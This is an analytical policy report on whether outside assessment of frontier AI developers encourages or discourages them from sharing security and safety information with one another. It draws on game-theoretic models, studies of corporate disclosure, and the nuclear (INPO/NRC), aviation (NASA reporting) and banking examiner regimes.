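When detection is weak and reports lead to no enforcement, sharing requires a discount factor of at least 0.77. If new scrutiny exposes every concealment but also raises the enforcement cost to 1, the threshold falls to 0.60, so scrutiny and sharing are complements. If the same scrutiny raises the enforcement cost to 2, the threshold rises to 0.80, and they are substitutes. At a cost of 3 or more, even perfect detection can't help, because the developers gain nothing from sharing with each other. Only the threat of a fine would then make them share, and they might respond to that threat by not looking for problems to report.

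Scrutiny and sharing are complements when assessors make concealment easier to detect, or openness easier to reward, without adding much to the disadvantages of being open. They are substitutes when developers expect assessors, regulators or courts to use what they share against them, and this discourages sharing more than the risk of exposure encourages it.

Assessors could also displace sharing by carrying lessons between developers themselves. Suppose each developer gets information worth 2 per round from assessors, whether or not it shares. If this duplicates part of what its rival would have told it, losing the rival's cooperation lowers its payoff by only 1 per round instead of 3. With d at 0.2 and no enforcement cost, the required discount factor rises from 0.77 to 0.91. Developers might then stop sharing with one another and receive only what the assessors pass on.

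### Do the assumptions fit frontier developers?

Having few rivals helps sustain sharing in some ways, because each can watch the others closely and a threat to stop sharing is credible when everyone knows who is in the group. But members of a slightly larger group have more to lose if sharing ends. With six developers, each of whose reports is worth 5 to each of the others, full sharing is worth 23 per round to each developer, and the required discount factor at d = 0.2 falls from 0.77 to 0.30. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of a larger group, since reports from different companies will often overlap, and five developers may be unwilling to abandon a useful arrangement just because they suspect the sixth.

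Expecting the relationship to end is probably a greater obstacle to sharing than ordinary impatience. If developers share weekly and a rival takes about a year on average to notice concealment, the weekly discount factor must be at least 0.97. A developer would meet this requirement even if it valued next year's benefits at only about a fifth of this year's. But a developer that thinks it will soon be far ahead of its rivals, or out of business, has little to fear from losing their cooperation.

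Several of the models assume that firms are identical, but frontier developers differ. If the leading developer's reports are worth 5 to a follower and the follower's are worth only 1 to the leader, the leader loses 1 in every round of mutual sharing and will refuse to share no matter how patient it is. It might still share if the follower had something else to offer, or if a breach at the follower would also harm the leader. The second condition holds for jailbreaks that work on both companies' models, but applies less to a stolen password.

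Flaws also differ in how much they cost to admit. Two developers might exchange routine warnings that cost 2 each until one of them has a breach that would cost 20 to reveal. At d = 0.2, the prospect of losing future sharing would persuade it to disclose the breach only if its discount factor were at least 0.97. Members of a sharing group could therefore exchange many messages while concealing their worst incidents, which an assessor who only counted messages would miss.

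Gordon and colleagues set aside the possibility that a firm profits when a competitor suffers a breach. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they may benefit from a rival's breach, which would make free-riding more tempting. But an incident at one developer could also bring regulation or public distrust to all of them. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger. All these models also treat a firm as a single decision-maker, whereas an engineer who wants to warn a colleague at another company may need permission from a lawyer whose job is to limit legal risk.

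AI may also be changing the value of a warning. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that confidential disclosure protects defenders only if attackers don't already know the flaw, repairs arrive before attackers rediscover it, and attackers need time to work out an exploit from the published patch. AI agents now find flaws cheaply and independently, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. If warnings often arrive too late, their average value to a rival might fall from 5 to 3. The payoff from mutual sharing would then be only 1 per round, and the required discount factor at d = 0.2 would rise to 0.91. But a leak would also do less harm if attackers were about to find the flaw anyway, so the cost of sharing might fall too.

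Landolt and colleagues model a developer that decides when to release a new AI model to defenders and to attackers. Releasing it to both at once doesn't help defenders and may hurt them, because a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker has fewer steps to complete. Giving defenders the model first restores their head start. The exact length of the best head start deserves little weight, because the capability estimates come from a panel of language models and the defender in the game can see the attacker's progress perfectly. The game doesn't include rival developers, but a rival's security team is also a defender. Early access would let that team search its own systems for flaws that the first developer could never have warned it about. It would also give the rival an early look at the product, at a cost that could be well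 above 2.

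## Statistical and interview studies of disclosure under scrutiny

Researchers have measured how scrutiny affects what companies disclose in environmental regulation, computer security and financial auditing. These studies don't cover AI developers, and most concern disclosure to authorities, customers or investors, not to competitors. But their results can help test some of the economic models' predictions, for example that firms stop looking for problems when they fear punishment.

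### Factories that report their own violations

Much of the evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 policy on self-policing. A facility that finds a violation must report it in writing within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. In return, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine if the facility found the violation through a systematic programme of self-audits, and otherwise reduces that part by 75%. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* recounts critics' objection that the policy was only a guideline and gave firms no enforceable right to the reduction. Nearly 3,500 facilities nonetheless used it between 1997 and 2003.

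Short and Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy in the two years to September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used the policy but whose violations had come to light. The comparison group may explain the result. Regulators often catch companies by inspecting them, so the companies in that group had probably been inspected often too.

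Inspections may also prompt firms to disclose mainly what will do them little harm. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared self-disclosed violations with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered, and questioned the agency's claim of success because the typical disclosure was minor. Companies used the policy more to disclose missed paperwork than to disclose illegal emissions.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities behaved better after coming forward. It matched 688 disclosing facilities with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. The study measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, which regular internal checks should help prevent. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases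 than the comparison group would predict, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often.

The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean recent records, whose releases and inspections both fell by 23%. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and inspections did not detectably change. The difference between the two groups' declines in releases is only borderline significant. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosing firms improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that regulators were therefore justified in shifting their attention elsewhere.

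Matching cannot rule out a hidden common cause, such as a new manager who both reports violations and repairs tanks. The facilities also report their own accidental releases, so one that concealed them would appear to have improved. Self-reporting could also hide a real improvement, since a facility that starts auditing itself carefully should find more releases to report. A smaller study of 178 chemical plants found similar emissions trends whether or not a plant had used the policy.

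It would be hard to repeat this research on frontier developers, because there are too few of them to match each discloser with a similar company that did not disclose. Disclosure would be less likely to reduce inspections, because an authority overseeing five developers has little reason to stop visiting any of them, whereas an agency with thousands of sites has to trust some. Some regulators may also not see disclosure as a good sign. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a firm, but another said that a firm with one mistake was probably making others.

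### Legal privilege and the missing report

A factory that discloses under the EPA's policy knows roughly what it will get in return, but a company that investigates a computer breach may be producing evidence for people who want to sue it. To find out how companies respond to this risk, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023).

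In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, but two rules allow a company to withhold some of them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with an outside expert who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Companies that suspect a breach therefore often call a law firm first and have it hire the investigators.

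This doesn't always work, because neither rule is meant to protect ordinary business documents. In 2019 a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the data of 100 million customers. The bank's law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant and received its report first. A federal court still ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing. The bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, had passed the report to technical staff and managers, and couldn't show that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit.

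Other courts have since ruled the same way. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's briefing, describes a 2021 decision against another law firm, Clark Hill, which had shared its breach report widely and used it in its operations. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a more recent case in which a company claimed both kinds of protection for a report on a ransomware attack and lost on both. Under these rulings, the more people who read a report and act on it, the harder it is to argue that it was legal advice.

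Many lawyers have concluded that it is safest not to have a written report on a security breach. About half of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed routinely told investigators not to write a final report. One estimated that investigators had written reports in three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. Several were especially reluctant to have a report written when the client's security had been very poor, so the most instructive breaches may be the least documented.

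Written recommendations worry lawyers too. One lawyer gave the example of a client that receives nine recommendations and carries out three. If one of the other six would have prevented a later breach, a plaintiff has written proof that the company knew what to do. Lawyers often prefer to pass recommendations on orally, and many considered this good enough. Investigators disagreed, and one pointed out that reading out a list of 7,000 internet addresses is impractical.

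Outsiders receive even less. Insurers, who often pay for the investigation, almost never see anything in writing. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't provide copies or let anyone photograph the screen. External auditors were refused more often than insurers or regulators, and some lawyers said the possibility that an auditor would request a report was a further reason not to have one written, which is a chilling effect of scrutiny itself. Other companies can also be denied useful information. One lawyer had asked opposing counsel for indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognise the same attack, but they refused.

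There was much less evidence that companies stop looking for weaknesses. Courts protect security tests done before a breach even less than investigations done after one, but most interviewees thought companies test anyway, because preventing a break-in matters more than avoiding an awkward document. Some lawyers worried that clients would test less. More commonly, lawyers edited the results to remove dramatic language and red warning labels, and one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft.

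This partly answers whether companies under legal threat record less or only choose their words more carefully. Before a breach they mostly choose their words more carefully, and after one they also record less. The finding about testing may not hold for every kind of test an AI developer runs. A developer protects itself by finding and closing a hole in its own network, but a test that shows its model could help strangers build a weapon mostly protects other people, so the developer has less private benefit to weigh against the legal risk.

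Interviews also can't establish how common a practice is. Schwarcz and colleagues recruited many of the lawyers they interviewed from firms that insurers recommend, and these lawyers were the most inclined to forbid reports. They didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers, who would probably have a large say in the decision at a frontier developer. One investigator said that only the most sophisticated clients still ask for reports, and only after the most complicated incidents. A frontier developer could be such a client. Both main groups of interviewees also had a commercial interest in the practices they described, because investigators are paid to fix what they recommend fixing, and lawyers keep control of an investigation for as long as privilege seems essential.

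### What overcomes the reluctance

Lawyers cooperated more with authorities that had power over the client. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, because the client would have to deal with it again. Many saw no point in answering requests from the Federal Trade Commission, since they expected it either to do nothing or to punish the company however much it cooperated. A state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted from insurers that had suffered breaches, because it could revoke their licences.

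Contracts can also require disclosure. Companies that handle payment cards must let a certified investigator examine a breach of card data and share the findings with the card industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that this investigation would be open to plaintiffs and ran a second, privileged one for its lawyers. AI developers that form a group to share security information could adopt a similar requirement, though members might still keep their frankest analysis for a privileged investigation.

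Schwarcz and colleagues propose treating the analysis of a breach separately from the facts. Everything a company writes while responding to a breach would be privileged, and the company would not lose the privilege by sharing it with insurers, auditors or business partners. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. American law already lets companies share privileged material with certain information-sharing bodies without losing the privilege, but this doesn't make a document privileged in the first place, so a lawyer who doubts that a report would be protected still has reason not to commission it.

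Some evidence on legal protections of this kind comes from the American states that shielded environmental self-audits. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege for audit documents and limited immunity from fines tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging firms to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, because firms had less reason to prevent it. States that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, and pollution is only an indirect measure of how candidly firms examined themselves. For AI developers, the result favours protecting what a company writes about an incident over excusing the conduct that led to it.

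### Do auditors find what companies leave out?

Financial auditing shows what happens when outsiders check what a company says about itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed American companies to report whether their internal controls work, and at many companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared these reports and opinions at 3,398 companies with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them between 2005 and 2015.

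An adverse opinion from the auditor was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, and a statement from managers that controls were effective with 2.9% fewer. The auditor's opinion was therefore about three times as informative, but neither was a strong predictor. Auditors' opinions were least accurate in the areas they had least reason to examine. In 88% of breaches involving laptops and other portable devices, the auditor had judged the controls effective, and audits were also poor at identifying weaknesses that led to hacking. They did better on payment card fraud, where the auditor had given an adverse opinion in every case, but the data contained only 12 such breaches.

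These figures depend on which breaches became public, and by industry estimates only 3% to 30% did. If companies with adverse opinions were also more willing to admit breaches, some of the 8.5% reflects candour rather than weak security.

The earlier research that Westland reviews provides more evidence about what companies leave out. In one sample, 90% of the companies whose controls failed the audited assessment had stated in their own reports for the same period that their controls were effective. Rice and Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and found no evidence that managers or auditors were more likely to be penalised for failing to report weak controls. Companies that had reported the weaknesses were more likely to face class actions and to lose their managers and auditors.

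Adverse opinions fell from 16.9% of audits in 2004 to about 2% by 2009. Either controls had improved or companies had become better at persuading auditors, and the opinions alone are not enough to tell which. Anyone who relies on repeated assessments of an AI developer will face the same ambiguity. The 8.5% figure is a poor guide to AI assessments because these auditors were examining controls over financial reporting, whereas an AI assessor could test the protection of model weights directly.

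### Telling customers and regulators

Breach notification laws require a company to tell the people whose data it has lost, an authority, or both. The first, California's, took effect in 2003, and every American state now has one. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours, where feasible, to notify an authority of any breach likely to put people at risk, and if the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*). American laws often allow 30 to 60 days, and notification letters show that American companies on average took as long as the law allowed. A deadline can therefore become the normal delay, which would be a serious drawback for AI vulnerabilities that matter for only a few weeks.

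The EU law also requires companies to document the facts, effects and remedy of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. Companies that don't can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. These records may not be frank, however. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that when such rules require documentation, the firm writes a separate report and withholds the privileged one.

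Supporters of breach notification laws expect companies to improve their security for fear of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The study compared sales at 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with sales at 114 stores farther from one, over 20 weeks around the announcement of the theft. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, but the estimated difference was zero.

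This evidence has several limitations. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, although the figures for customer visits rule out a drop of more than about 5%. The data covered only debit card purchases through one bank, and a decline that affected all the stores equally wouldn't have shown up. The breach also became public through a journalist rather than a notification law. Another study cited by Hydari and colleagues found that customers of a breached retailer spent less through the affected sales channel, but they moved to the retailer's other channels and the effect faded.

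Lost sales were a smaller threat to Home Depot than other costs. Its warning to investors listed liabilities, litigation and repairs, but not lost sales, and Westland puts the cost of the breach at $232 million. This casts some doubt on the hope that customers will reward an AI developer for being open about security. However, an AI developer's largest customers are companies and governments, which may read a security report more carefully than a retail shopper would.

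### Patching under threat of publication

Software vendors face a different kind of pressure, because whoever finds a flaw can publish it without the vendor's agreement. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied flaws recorded by CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and by the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw became public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Publication may not account for the whole difference, because flaws that become public early may differ from the rest. For instance, attackers may already be using them.

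Private warnings can help too. Hydari and colleagues cite Zhuang and others, who found that firms improved their security after learning of their vulnerabilities.

The patching result applies most directly to flaws that outsiders find in AI models, such as jailbreaks. A deadline for public disclosure could make a developer act sooner, but if repairing a model takes longer than patching a program, the deadline would also give attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Outsiders cannot threaten to disclose a weakness that only the developer knows about.

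### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the firms faced different recipients, different penalties and different chances of being found out.

| What the firm might disclose | Who would receive it | Could they use it against the firm? | Might it come out anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An environmental violation | The regulator | Yes, but usually with a reduced fine | Yes, if inspectors visit |
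| An analysis of why a breach happened | Plaintiffs, if a court orders it | Yes, as evidence of negligence | Not if nobody writes it |
| The fact of a breach | Customers and authorities | Yes, through lawsuits and fines | Often, through journalists or criminals |
| Weak financial controls | Investors | Yes, through class actions | Yes, if the auditor finds them |
| A software flaw that an outsider found | The public | Mostly through bad publicity | Yes, when the finder publishes |

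The last column may matter most. An inspector can find a leaking tank even if the factory doesn't report it, so a manager who expects an inspection can gain by reporting the leak first. But a company can avoid the risk that a written analysis creates by never commissioning one. Scrutiny that raises the chance of discovery should therefore lead companies to disclose more events, while the threat of lawsuits reduces what they write about the causes.

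If frontier developers behave the same way, more scrutiny could lead them to admit more incidents to one another but explain each one less. A bare notice of an intrusion would prompt a rival to check its own systems. To know where to look, the rival would also need the technical traces of the attack and an account of which defences failed, which lawyers were most reluctant to release. This is an extrapolation, since none of these researchers measured what companies tell their competitors. A developer's rivals cannot fine it, but a plaintiff could request anything it sends them in writing.

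## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and banking

In the United States, nuclear operators, airlines and banks have answered to government inspectors for decades while exchanging safety or security information in confidence. Their history offers some evidence on whether firms under government inspection will explain their failures to one another.

### Nuclear power: peer review beside a regulator

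After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission concluded that obeying regulations was not enough. It urged the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every American nuclear operator joined.

INPO passes lessons between plants and evaluates each plant. Its staff screen reports of equipment failures and mistakes and send members an account of any that could happen elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, INPO warned members that a type of relief valve could leak badly if its nozzle was set wrongly.

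The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own description of its evaluations. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A full peer review brings in 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other utilities. The experts watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and briefs the utility's chief executive in person, often adding hunches about problems that haven't yet affected performance.

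Members may not pass INPO's reports outside their own companies or use them for competitive advantage, and should avoid bringing INPO into lawsuits. INPO shares general lessons with every plant, but it keeps grades private and doesn't tell one utility the details of another's evaluation.

A poor evaluation can still have consequences. An insurer owned by the utilities receives the reports and checks them for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to its board and eventually suspend its membership.

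The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the same plants, and can fine them. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) set out how it would work with INPO. NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations at the plant, and NRC managers could read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC would itself pursue an INPO finding only if it involved a significant safety problem and there was no reasonable alternative. If an evaluation led a utility to discover a violation, the NRC would treat it like any other violation a utility had found itself. The agreement wasn't legally binding. The two bodies signed a new version in 2022, and the NRC scheduled a meeting under it for August 2026.

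INPO's confidentiality doesn't cover violations of federal regulations. When INPO finds something that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility's managers. If the utility doesn't report a violation, INPO undertakes to make sure that the NRC finds out.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found no evidence that the NRC, the regulator, was then using the industry's private INPO evaluations in place of its own inspections. Earlier, though, the NRC had cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar and more thorough reviews. These inspections rose from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, then fell to between three and six a year.

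GAO also found that the NRC had dropped about 12 safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen. One of the dropped notices concerned the relief valves. Utilities lost little information, but the public could not read INPO's warnings as it could the NRC's notices. It could still read the utilities' reports of individual events, but not the conclusion that other plants might have the same problem.

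GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had said. The 2007 agreement partly met this recommendation by letting the NRC treat an INPO warning as one reason for dropping a notice, but not as the only reason. A good private system for sharing information therefore led the NRC to inspect and publish somewhat less.

### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO gave the NRC these reports voluntarily, on condition that the NRC keep them secret. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Act, which protects confidential commercial information. Although INPO is a nonprofit, the courts counted its reports as commercial because their release could affect the fortunes of the utilities, as the Department of Justice explains in its guide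 to the exemption.

The harder question was whether the reports were "confidential". Since 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington had treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier. In 1987 a panel of the court found too little evidence that release would make information harder for the NRC to get, since it could order utilities to hand over the reports. In 1991 the court asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO. Their testimony would have been direct evidence about whether disclosure would make employees less candid, but the full court set the ruling aside and reheard the case.

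In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies must supply. It adopted an easier test for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that companies would probably stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidence. That may well be right, but the case did not establish it as a fact.

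Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could now conspire to keep information secret, by having companies volunteer what the agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. In dissent, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, argued that companies could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough.

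The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, but it broadened the exemption further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which concerned a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp spending at individual grocery stores. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner no longer had to show substantial competitive harm.

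A 2016 amendment to the Act limits the effect of that ruling by allowing agencies to withhold information only if they can foresee harm from its release. The Second Circuit (2022) applied this requirement to Exemption 4. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, a law firm's note, explains that the decision requires some competitive harm, though it needn't be substantial. An American agency's promise of secrecy is therefore stronger than it was in 1984, but it isn't absolute.

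### Aviation: confessing to someone who can't punish

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but it could also suspend their licences, and few people will confess to an agency that can punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and before the pandemic it was receiving about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

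NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the sender for details. They then remove the part of the form with the sender's name, stamp it with the date, and return it as proof of filing. NASA alerts people who can fix urgent hazards and publishes many of the anonymous reports in a searchable database.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report to NASA in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from radar or a witness, and in that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine or suspend the pilot if

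- the pilot filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; and
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

These conditions give a pilot a reason to report promptly even when someone else may have noticed the mistake. They also stop a reckless pilot from escaping punishment by filing a report. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

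Many airlines run a second system, in which a committee of company, union and FAA representatives reviews employees' reports and agrees on what to do. Airlines also pool reports and flight data through MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Each airline can compare itself with the whole industry without seeing another airline's records.

There is some evidence, though none from controlled studies, of how legal protection affects incident reporting. After two aircraft nearly collided on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers. According to accounts of the case, controllers' incident reports fell by about half over the following year. In Denmark, a 2001 law promised controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The law also made it an offence not to report,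 so the increase can't be credited to protection alone.

American experience suggests that smaller changes matter less. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity it gave people who filed reports with NASA, and the reporting system went on to grow. But in 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed for months because the company and the union could not agree on how far to protect pilots from discipline. Pilots seem to accept limits they know in advance more readily than the risk that an employer or a prosecutor might use a report in a way they didn't expect.

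### Banking: examiners inside, warnings between

Teams of federal examiners have long worked full-time inside the largest American banks, and some AI developers have begun to copy this arrangement with resident assessors. Examiners can see almost any record they ask for. They rate each bank, give its managers lists of problems to fix, and can issue formal orders and fines. Unlike NASA or INPO, they both learn about a bank's weaknesses and punish the bank for them.

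Banks tolerate these examinations partly because the process is secret. The examiners' reports and ratings are "confidential supervisory information", which legally belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy. A bank may show this information to its directors and staff and, under written agreements, to outside lawyers and auditors. It needs the regulator's permission to show it to anyone else, including another bank, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The secrecy is meant to keep banks candid and prevent a bad rating from starting a run on deposits.

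These rules cover examiners' conclusions but generally not a bank's ordinary business records. If intruders get into a bank and its examiners conclude that it had neglected its monitoring, the bank can send other banks the intruders' internet addresses and a description of their methods, but not the examiners' criticism. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar split for breach investigations, in which the analysis is protected and the technical facts are disclosed.

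Banks warn each other about security threats through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a nonprofit the industry set up in 1999. Members can leave their names off a warning, and they mark it with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). FS-ISAC doesn't inspect or score its members. Separately, since 2022, US banks have had to tell their main federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

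In banking, scrutiny has directly encouraged sharing. In 2014 the council that coordinates American bank examiners recommended that banks join FS-ISAC, and a bank has good reason to follow a recommendation from people who will later examine its security. But an examiner can check whether a bank has joined more easily than whether it contributes anything useful, so the recommendation may have produced some free-riders.

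Even resident examiners can miss things a bank doesn't want them to see. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had for a time stopped sending examiners its investment bank's daily profit figures. The bank told them it was worried about leaks. Whether or not that was the real reason, the case shows how fear of leaks can limit what a firm shares with its assessors as well as with its rivals.

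### How the designs compare

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | INPO and its members; the NRC can read them | NASA, then the public once NASA has removed the names | Examiners for weaknesses, FS-ISAC members for threats |
| Can the authority use them in enforcement? | Rarely, though utilities must report violations separately | No, except for accidents and crimes | Yes for examinations; threat warnings go through a separate body |
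| Who checks candour? | Visiting peers and the NRC's inspectors | Nobody directly, but radar and colleagues may reveal a mistake | Examiners, but only for what the bank tells them |
| What does the public see? | The NRC's inspection reports and utilities' event reports, but not INPO's evaluations | Many reports, without names | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or most findings |

In each industry, the body that spreads lessons has no power to fine anyone. Each industry also has a separate duty to report serious events to an authority, so a firm can't shield an accident from legal action by describing it in confidence.

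The designs differ most on candour. NRC inspectors must read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility has reported every significant safety problem they describe. Since 1990, however, the NRC has told inspectors not to copy the evaluations or base regulatory action on them. An AI assessor could likewise read a developer's messages to its rivals to check whether the developer had left anything out, but take no copies that a plaintiff could later demand. The developer would have to trust that reading the messages does not influence what the assessor looks for next, which is hard to guarantee.

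NASA relies on the volume of reports instead of checking whether pilots are candid. If only one pilot in ten reports a confusing runway sign, NASA will still hear about it. This approach would not work for a flaw that only one company knows about.

### Does confidential review hide failures?

Critics have long argued that secrecy protects companies more than it protects the public. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition campaigning against a reactor in New York State, complained to a senator that the NRC had handed part of its monitoring to INPO. The coalition objected that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC and that the public could not see them.

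The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had been criticising the plant's management in private for years, with little effect. After the shutdown it sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees concludes that peer pressure worked in this industry largely because the NRC could act against plants that ignored it.

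When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its examiners, about three times as many as comparable banks. Depositors learned this only when the Federal Reserve published its review of the failure. Publishing the warnings earlier might have forced the bank to act, or it might have started the run on its deposits sooner.

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make utilities and their staff less open. They also argued that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements, when the evaluations were meant to get it to exceed them. This second argument applies even if nobody conceals anything. A plant that scores 3 out of 5 against a standard of excellence may be legal and safe, but the public would not learn that from a headline about the score.

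There is also some evidence that the secrecy hides less than critics fear. NRC staff could not recall ever learning of a safety problem they needed to pursue by reading an INPO evaluation. They said INPO's findings were very general and their own inspectors usually already knew about significant problems. This suggests the NRC was missing little, but it also raises the question of how much the evaluations were finding.

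American nuclear plants have become more reliable since INPO began, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. No comparable group of plants had a regulator but no INPO, so the record isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Still, plants improved for decades under both a strong public regulator and a secretive private one.

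### How frontier AI differs

Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single detail in a report, such as the size of a model or the date of an incident, could identify its sender. An AI version of NASA's system could protect individual employees from punishment by their employers, but it could rarely hide which company they worked for. Having so few companies would make peer review easier in one respect, because a few reviewers could cover the whole industry. But INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from utilities for short assignments in 2025, and an AI equivalent would have to borrow its experts from the reviewed company's direct competitors.

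Rivalry is probably the bigger obstacle. When the utilities founded INPO, most had local monopolies and gained nothing from one another's troubles, while another Three Mile Island could have ruined them all. American utilities now compete in some areas, but INPO says they still share safety information, though not data about power markets. Competition doesn't have to end sharing, at least once firms have the habit and can separate safety from business. AI developers would find that separation harder, because a report on why a safeguard failed may reveal how the company trained its model, which is what its rivals would most like to know.

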